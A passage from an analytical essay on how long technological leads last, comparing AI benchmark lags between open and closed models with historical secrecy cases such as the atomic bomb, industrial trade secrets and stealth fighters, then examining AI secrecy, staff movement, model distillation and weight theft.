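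Developers can also train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. This training is a likely reason for the difference, but the private benchmarks may also cover harder skills. The Chrome test is public but still shows a wide gap.

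Unreleased models also hide part of the lead. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leader tests a model for two months before selling it and its follower releases a model immediately, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one.

Even a good index is an imperfect guide to how well models do useful work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each averaging 65 percent.

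In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two in the title, which were the top two on Epoch's index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model can lead the index and still fall short at ordinary office work.

A model that trails the leader can be cheaper to use. UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Once a cheaper model can do a task reliably, customers have little reason to pay for the leading one, so the leading developer may lose its commercial advantage in that task.

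### How quickly a leader loses its lead

No single developer stays in first place for long. Five changes of leader a year means a hazard rate of about 5, so by the formula in the first section, a lead that earns 10 a year is worth about 2. Rivals also soon match a leader's new capabilities. UK AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and they came from rival companies in the same month.

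America's lead over China has lasted much longer. Chinese models have repeatedly matched American models from a few months earlier, but no open-weight model took first place in Raschka's comparison, which goes back to May 2024. This fits the case described earlier, in which copiers never quite reach the leader's newest technology.

Two and a half years without an overtaking is weak evidence that none will happen. With a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, there would still be about a 27 percent chance of no overtaking in that time. The record is strong evidence only against rates above about 1.2 a year, which would put that chance below 5 percent.

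Forecasts disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models will grow or shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It put open models 4.4 months behind, but found that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and small errors in either rate would change the date greatly.

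Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) instead predicts that closed developers will pull ahead, partly because they have more revenue to invest and can train on feedback from their users. An earlier forecast, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, examined past lags in the same way as Raschka. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

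The effect of a sudden jump by the leader is even harder to predict. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months for the lag of open models did not predict whether they would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. K3.1 Pro roughly matched it by November, but that is a single case, and the next jump may depend on something harder to copy.

The usual lag calculation would also not show such a jump when it happened, because it uses only the date when the leader passed the follower's current score. If Fable 5.2 had scored 468 instead of 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind on 3 December.

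## How long did secrecy protect technological leads in the past?

American AI companies have kept leads of a few months while selling access to their models and publishing some of their research. A developer that kept its work secret might stay ahead for longer. Governments and companies have tried secrecy with weapons and industrial products. Their rivals often learned the secret within a year or two, but sometimes took a decade or more to use it.

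### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years.

The basic idea behind the atomic bomb was public before World War II. German chemists published their discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might be used to make a bomb. American and British scientists then stopped publishing on the subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

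Until August 1945, however, a government considering such a project had to accept that it might cost a fortune and fail. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work. Five days later the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the early atomic spies achieved, quotes the historian Michael Gordin on how the Soviets used the report as a guide to the methods of separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. They could also guess from its omissions which methods had failed.

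General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and cared a great deal about security, accepted publication because he thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical details. His critics thought a general outline would save the Soviets more time. Gordin judges the critics "more right than wrong".

Spies supplied many of the details anyway, handing over about 10,000 pages of technical material. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the material included methods of separating uranium, plans of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and data on a Canadian reactor. One spy also handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb.

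The most useful item was probably the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but separating enough uranium-235 from ordinary uranium is very hard. Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a reactor can make it out of ordinary uranium, but plutonium doesn't work in that design. Explosives have to squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides, which is much harder to get right.

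Two physicists on the project, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviets this design. The second copy reassured Soviet scientists, who had reason to expect execution if the test failed, that the first was not an American trick. The design also reduced the effect of the Western Allies' attempt to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it was good enough for making plutonium.

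The Soviets still had to build mines, large reactors and chemical plants to extract plutonium, in a country that the war had wrecked.

| | First reactor running | First bomb tested | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | July 1945 | 31 months |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | August 1949 | 32 months |

The Soviets had the bomb design before they had a reactor, yet they took as long as the Americans to get from a working reactor to a bomb. This suggests that the slow step was making plutonium rather than working out how to use it. Spying may still have helped, since the Soviets were poorer and might otherwise have taken longer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely saved the Soviets some time, but that they could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

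### The hydrogen bomb

The gap was shorter for hydrogen bombs, which get much of their power from fusing light atoms. How much shorter depends on which tests count as equivalent.

| What each side tested | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First hydrogen bomb, of any design | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
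| Two-stage hydrogen bomb with solid fuel | March 1954 | November 1955 | 21 months |

The nine-month figure understates the American lead. The American device of 1952 had two stages, with radiation from an atomic bomb compressing a separate supply of fusion fuel. It was about 25 times as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953, which had only one stage and got most of its energy from fission. However, the American device needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid and was far too heavy to use as a weapon, while an aircraft could have carried the Soviet bomb.

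Fuchs could not have passed on the two-stage design, because he was already in a British prison when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked it out in early 1951. Historians have found no firm evidence that another spy leaked it, and the Soviets may well have worked it out themselves. By then they had the reactors, materials and experienced physicists that they had lacked in 1945. The design gave the Americans a lead of no more than three years, even though it probably never leaked.

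### How quickly industrial secrets leak

Companies have less power than governments to keep people quiet. Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year. If a project takes three years from decision to launch, rivals will typically know about it by the halfway point.

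Learning about a technology takes less time than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread between companies, and found that the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures are consistent with Mansfield's, because a firm may know about a rival's invention for years before it produces work that cites it.

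Firms nevertheless find secrecy useful. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994. They asked managers what share of their recent innovations each method had effectively protected. In the survey, "lead time" means the advantage of being first.

| Method of protection | New products (%) | New processes (%) |
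|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Secrecy | 51.0 | 50.6 |
| Manufacturing capabilities | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| Sales and service | 42.7 | 30.7 |
| Patents | 34.8 | 23.3 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because firms often use several methods at once. For products, the difference between secrecy and lead time is too small to matter. For processes, secrecy is clearly ahead of lead time, since customers can take a product apart but rarely see the factory. Lead time did best in fields such as communications equipment, where managers said it protected 66 percent of new products, compared with 47 percent for secrecy.

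Patents ranked below both, partly because a firm has to publish its invention to patent it. Almost a quarter of respondents said this was their main reason for not patenting a recent invention. Secrecy had also become more popular. In a 1983 survey it was not among the top two methods of protecting products in any of 33 comparable industries, but by 1994 it was in the top two in 24 of them. One manager told Cohen and colleagues that an advantage of secrecy was that it is "cheap".

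In *Innovation and Appropriability*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023) used US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015, which covered more than 40,000 firms a year in all kinds of business. Firms still rated trade secrets as more important than patents, and about two-thirds said that ordinary patents were not important to them.

These surveys are compatible with Mansfield's finding that secrets leaked quickly. They measured whether secrecy helped, not how long it lasted, and a year of secrecy may be enough for a firm to reach the market first and build up its factories and sales staff.

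Theft can be very costly to the victim even when the thief gains little. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms, mostly for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Firms had no such losses when the attempt failed. In one failed attempt, the authorities arrested a technical director at the paint company Valspar before he could deliver its secrets to a competitor.

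The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. A stolen technology probably stays valuable longer in these industries, whereas in a fast-moving field it may soon be out of date.

American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 percent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that Chinese exporters took over that share of the world market. They are less sure of these results, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Export figures also would not include anything Chinese firms gained at home.

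### Eleven thousand secret patents

The American government tried secrecy on a much larger scale in the Second World War. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half of all applications at the height of the war. The government lifted most of the orders on 30 November 1945 but kept those on nuclear technology.

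To test whether the secrecy orders worked, Gross looked for technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, these words were no more common in other patents and in books than comparable new words were, but that year their use jumped. The orders therefore seem to have kept the inventions out of public view for up to five years.

This doesn't show that enemies lacked the technology. Germany, for example, had developed its own radar before the war, so American secrecy orders could not have kept radar from the Germans.

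The orders had several costs:

- **Delay.** Secret applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer than similar ones to become patents.
- **Lost sales.** Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms. Almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, though the difference later disappeared.
- **Firms leaving the field.** Firms with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts.
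- **Fewer later inventions.** Among patents from inventors without such contracts, those that stayed secret for longer were less likely to receive citations from later patents.

Most of the shortfall in citations came from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and it then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of inventions that would have built on the secret ones. Inventors did eventually use the ideas, but they started late.

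Kokotajlo's model of a project that hoards its ideas assumes that secrecy does not slow the project, which finds 12 ideas a year whether or not it publishes them. In wartime America, however, secrecy also slowed inventors on the same side, who could not build on work they were not allowed to see. A company can avoid some of this slowdown by sharing its secrets internally, but it still misses improvements that outsiders might have made.

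### Why stolen plans did not produce a stealth fighter

The strongest case for a durable lead is stealth, the use of shapes and materials that make an aircraft hard to detect by radar. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, but without the engine its designers intended.

China had plenty of information about stealth technology. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) recounts that a Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and that American engineering professors published more from the 1980s on. Chinese and Russian experts examined an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in the 1990s. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) also describes Chinese hacks in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

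Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 has 1.7 million. Each added part can interact badly with the others, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre in an engine can matter.

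Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit: people learn it from experience and can't easily write it down. It is also spread among thousands of engineers and skilled workers, so a rival can't get it by recruiting one person or stealing one set of files. In Gady's (2019) interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent over $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He was answering one of the objections the two had heard most often, that a country can build anything if it wants to enough.

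Gilli and Gilli contrast this with the dreadnought. Germany put its first dreadnought into service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain, although it had far less access to British technology than China has had to American technology. By 1913 Japan had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that America needs export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough, and that intellectual property law probably keeps China from important parts of the industrial base it would need to catch up. If so, some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity may be due to law. The article adds that they say little about how the arms trade spreads military technology, although even great powers trade weapons.

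The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies aren't difficult to copy. He also warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the subject with Gilli and Gilli in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Horowitz's warning seems most relevant to technologies made largely of software and ordinary commercial parts, while a jet engine is close to the opposite extreme.

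China has since made progress even with engines. In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of one apparently flying with the Chinese WS-15 engine, according to Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that J-20s with the WS-15 are now entering service. On paper the WS-15 is more powerful than the F-22's engine, but its reliability is unproven.

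America's lead in stealth fighters therefore lasted about 12 years if the first J-20s count as a match for the F-22, and at least 20 if the engine has to match too. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that copying had become slow, not that it was impossible. But China was also much poorer than America when it started, so complexity may not explain the whole delay.

### Three kinds of secret

To catch up, a rival needs to know that something is possible, know how to do it, and have the means to do it. Rivals in these cases lacked different combinations of the three, which helps explain why some leads lasted much longer than others.

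| What the rival lacked | Case | How long the protection lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that it is possible, or that someone is trying | Atomic bomb | Until Hiroshima at the latest |
| | A firm's decision to develop a product | 12 to 18 months |
| Knowledge of how to do it | Plutonium bomb design | Spies passed it on before the first test |
| | Details of a new industrial product or process | About a year |
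| | Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 3 years at most |
| | American wartime patents | Up to 5 years, from the public |
| The ability to do it | Making plutonium and a bomb from it | 4 years |
| | Building a stealth fighter | 12 to 20 years |

Using a technology usually reveals that it works. The United States could not end a war with the atomic bomb and also hide that the bomb worked. The method for making a technology can stay secret after the technology is used, especially if it is a process inside a factory, but rivals can steal the method or work it out for themselves.

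A leader can keep an advantage in doing something even when everyone knows it has the ability, because rivals need years to train people and build plants. They can shorten that time by hiring people who already have the experience, as American chemical firms did with German chemists in the nineteenth century. The leader can also lose the ability through neglect. Andrea Gilli told Gady that experience in making weapons perishes quickly when a country stops using it.

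Hiding a design adds to a lead only if the rival would otherwise be ready to use it. The Soviets had the design for a plutonium bomb by mid-1945 but no large reactor to make plutonium until 1948. If they had received the design two years later, they might still have tested their bomb in 1949, provided they could have built the same reactors without it.

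## Can an AI developer keep its lead by secrecy?

An AI developer's methods can reach its rivals through publications, departing staff, products and theft. The developer can restrict each of these channels, though doing so has drawbacks, but it can't stop rivals from making the same discoveries themselves. In the earlier formula h = n + c, secrecy mainly lowers c, the rate at which followers catch up by copying. In AI so far, secrecy seems to have gained developers months rather than years.

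### From open publication to closed

In the mid-2010s researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI work at conferences and posted it online. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the effects of even greater openness would depend on what developers shared.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
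|---|---|
| Algorithms, scientific results and source code | Narrows the gap between developers, who then differ mainly in computing power and data |
| What its systems can do, and what it expects next | Helps governments and the public prepare, but may make rivals race harder |
| Safety methods | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good, since rivals who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to rush |

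Secrecy about science also favours large groups, a point Bostrom made without numbers. Suppose one group has twice as many researchers as another and makes discoveries twice as fast. If the groups share everything and only one insight is missing, the larger group finds it first two-thirds of the time. If they share nothing and each has to make ten discoveries by itself, the larger group finishes first about 94 percent of the time.

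Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later. Ideas published long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so the developer loses little by publishing them. But a developer that can close whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share advanced AI with everyone.

American developers have become more secretive. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

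Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish weights and detailed papers. This resembles Kokotajlo's model of a hoarding project, in which the leader reads its rivals' ideas while keeping its own secret.

### Staff who change employers

Even if a company bans publishing, employees can take its methods to rivals when they change jobs. Suppose 50 people know a valuable method, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of leaving for a rival. About five would leave each year, so the method would stay inside the company for about ten weeks on average. If only five people knew it, that average would rise to two years, but the other 45 couldn't use or improve it.

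Trade secret law forbids departing employees to take documents or pass on secrets, but it is hard to enforce when they carry the secrets in their memory. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Fewer people move from American companies to Chinese ones than between American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. This may be one reason American companies overtake one another so often while America has kept its lead over China.

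### What o1 gave away

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also said that o1 did better the longer it was allowed to think.

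DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. It released R1, with its weights and a paper on the training method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024.

The method in DeepSeek's paper was surprisingly simple:

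1. DeepSeek started with its language model V3.
2. It gave the model problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The model saw no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its answers became longer as it learned to check its own work.
3. The reasoning was hard to read, so for R1 itself DeepSeek began again from V3 with a few thousand worked examples, followed by more reinforcement learning.

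The paper also describes DeepSeek's attempts to score each step of the reasoning and to search through possible steps as a chess program does. These approaches were more complicated and had not worked well for DeepSeek. Because OpenAI did not disclose its method, rivals may have lost some time on unsuccessful approaches like these.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek copied anything beyond the idea. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It added that V3's training data came from the web and could contain text those models had written. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accepted that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot published a similar method within days of R1.

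Secrecy therefore protected o1's method for about four months, and even that probably overstates its effect. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, so it was already working on the problem. It might have developed a similar method without o1, only later.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Once a model is on sale, rivals can also learn from it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word once meant only training a model to match the probabilities that another model gave to each possible output. Companies don't usually reveal those probabilities in full, so distillation today mostly means collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones.

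In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this to its Claude models, in over 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, operating a computer, vision |
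| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

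Hiding Claude's reasoning did not fully protect the model. DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower that can get around the access rules can therefore start learning from a leader's new model almost as soon as it is released.

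According to the law and security journal Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Anthropic believes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also counted exchanges without measuring how much they improved anyone's model. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Even that many could help teach a narrow skill, since DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to a set of smaller models.

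The accusations grew during the year. In September several American agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, though the disclosures don't show how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. This was about nine times the total for the three companies in February, so Anthropic's defences had not ended the practice. One of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved Anthropic's strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

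China's Ministry of Commerce defended the companies, calling the American claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but objects to the false accounts and to rivals using it without permission. When American officials said Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

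Ending distillation might not set China back for long. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for giants such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough for followers to use as teachers and may be easier to distill from than closed ones.

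### Stealing the model

A thief who takes a model's weights doesn't have to distill it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. An intruder sending it out at 100 megabytes a second would need less than three hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the theft would take almost 12 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025.

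Two incidents in October 2026 showed other weak points. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that did not expose weights or source code, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

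A developer's conversations and messages may be more useful to a rival than its model weights, because they can reveal how the developer trained the model and what failed, which helps the rival build the next one. Stolen weights give the rival only today's model, which at the current pace will be out of date within months.

A stolen model is also easier to use than stolen plans for a stealth fighter, because anyone with enough suitable chips can run it.

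### Sell it or keep it?

A developer can close the product channel entirely by not selling its best model. It loses the income from sales but can still use the model for its own research.

Suppose followers catch up at a rate of 1 a year through their own work, and at a further 1 a year by studying and distilling the product. A leader that sells its model stays ahead for six months on average, and one that keeps it to itself for a year. Selling brings in 10 a year, either kind of leader gets a benefit worth u a year from using the model in its own research, and the discount rate is 5 percent. By the formula for the value of a lead, the two choices are worth:

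- **Selling:** (10 + u) / (0.05 + 2)
- **Keeping:** u / (0.05 + 1)

Keeping the model is better only if u is more than 10.5. Even though secrecy doubles the length of the lead, the model has to be worth slightly more to the developer's own researchers than all its customers will pay for it. The example also leaves out the fact that sales pay for chips and staff. If AI came to do most AI research, u could be very large, which would make keeping the model more attractive.

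Developers have looked for a compromise between secrecy and full release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly, but that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking capabilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The American government has gone further, rejecting or pulling back several unreleased models, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The article also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, examines such models more closely than the public knew.

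OpenAI and the government restricted these models for safety reasons, but the restrictions also keep rivals from distilling them. This may do little to protect a lead. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that delaying or restricting models such as Mythos and Fable probably wouldn't change much, because some Chinese companies don't need to distill. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests after about five months, which fits this view. But nobody knows how long it would have taken if Mythos 5 had been easier or harder to access.

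Withholding a model also hides how far ahead the leader is, which may keep rivals in the race, as in the patent races that Fudenberg and colleagues analyzed.

### The encryption findings

The most closely guarded AI results of 2026 concern encryption, though Anthropic had been open about such work in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

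Later findings did concern systems in use, and the companies handled them differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the official "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

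VandeHei says the secret had been kept for months and that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. But on 28 November, Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that outsiders were speculating that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. The official warnings in December confirmed that there was something to find. Rivals still don't have the method, but they now know roughly where to look, as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima.

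VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies paused it. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues against slowing the research. She accepts, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that companies should be careful about what they disclose and when, because defenders need time to respond. But she thinks a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, and that no one can assume these discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is also common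 among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement.

The findings support Goldwasser on this point. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and a third was making progress, so others can probably do the same. If four other groups were able to look, and each had a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the first success would come after an average of six months.

Six months could still be worth having, because secrecy only has to preserve a lead until people have replaced the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. Many other organisations will take longer, and upgrading later can't protect messages an adversary has already recorded. Stopping the research would be harder to justify than secrecy, because a company that doesn't look for weaknesses can't warn anyone about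 them.

### What secrecy costs the developer

Secrecy makes hiring harder. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations, and that the most capable young researchers probably care most about this. High salaries can partly offset this disadvantage, and American companies have kept attracting talent since they became more closed.

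Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes. The HAWK attack was easy to verify, since anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. Subtler results are harder to check, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. Even a computer-checked proof may prove the wrong thing if the theorem is badly worded, and noticing this often takes a human expert. A company that keeps such a result secret has to rely on its own experts.

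Encryption as a whole benefits from public attacks, because people trust the schemes that survive them. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world is still choosing its new encryption standards.

A developer gets frequent feedback on whether its AI works, but much less on whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Bostrom therefore expected outsiders to improve safety research more than capabilities research. He thought a developer could let them work on safety and examine its plans without publishing everything it knew. This would preserve more of its lead than full openness, but each outsider with detailed access could leak information.

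### A closed national project

Supporters of secrecy can fairly reply that nobody has seriously tried it in AI. OpenAI announced o1 publicly and sold access to it, so the four months before R1 was released don't show what a project with military security could achieve.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for secrecy in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American AI companies protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect giving them to China. He expected the US government to take over AGI development in the late 2020s, with researchers working in secure facilities. He assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of about three a year, so two years of secret discoveries would help as much as having ten times the computing power. He wanted a long lead partly so that the project could slow down for safety. In November 2024,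 a commission that advises Congress on China also called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, though its main recommendation was to fund private companies through long-term contracts.

A national project would have some advantages over a single company. If it absorbed all the leading American developers, they would no longer lose secrets to one another, and none of them could independently discover what another was hiding. The project could vet its staff and restrict their movements more tightly than a company can. It would not need customers, so it could keep its models off the market and prevent rivals from distilling them.

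But the Manhattan Project had all these advantages, and two of its physicists still gave away the bomb's design. A national AI project would also have to hire far more widely than the government usually does for secret work, because many of the best AI researchers in America are foreign citizens. It couldn't hide its data centres from satellites, and rivals would notice if the leading American companies stopped releasing models, just as Flerov noticed when the physics papers stopped.

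The benefit of secrecy depends most on how fast China would progress without American work to learn from. Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of American developers while reading American papers, using American products and, by Anthropic's account, distilling American models. If most of their progress comes from copying, a closed American project might extend the lead to years. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that much of it comes from their own research, which a closed project would do little to slow.

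## Can a country keep its lead by cutting a rival off?

Secrecy lowers c, the rate of copying, in the formula h = n + c. A country can also try to lower n, the rate at which followers catch up through their own research, by denying them the resources for that research. In AI this mostly means denying them computing power, or compute, because a few companies outside China supply nearly all of the best AI chips.

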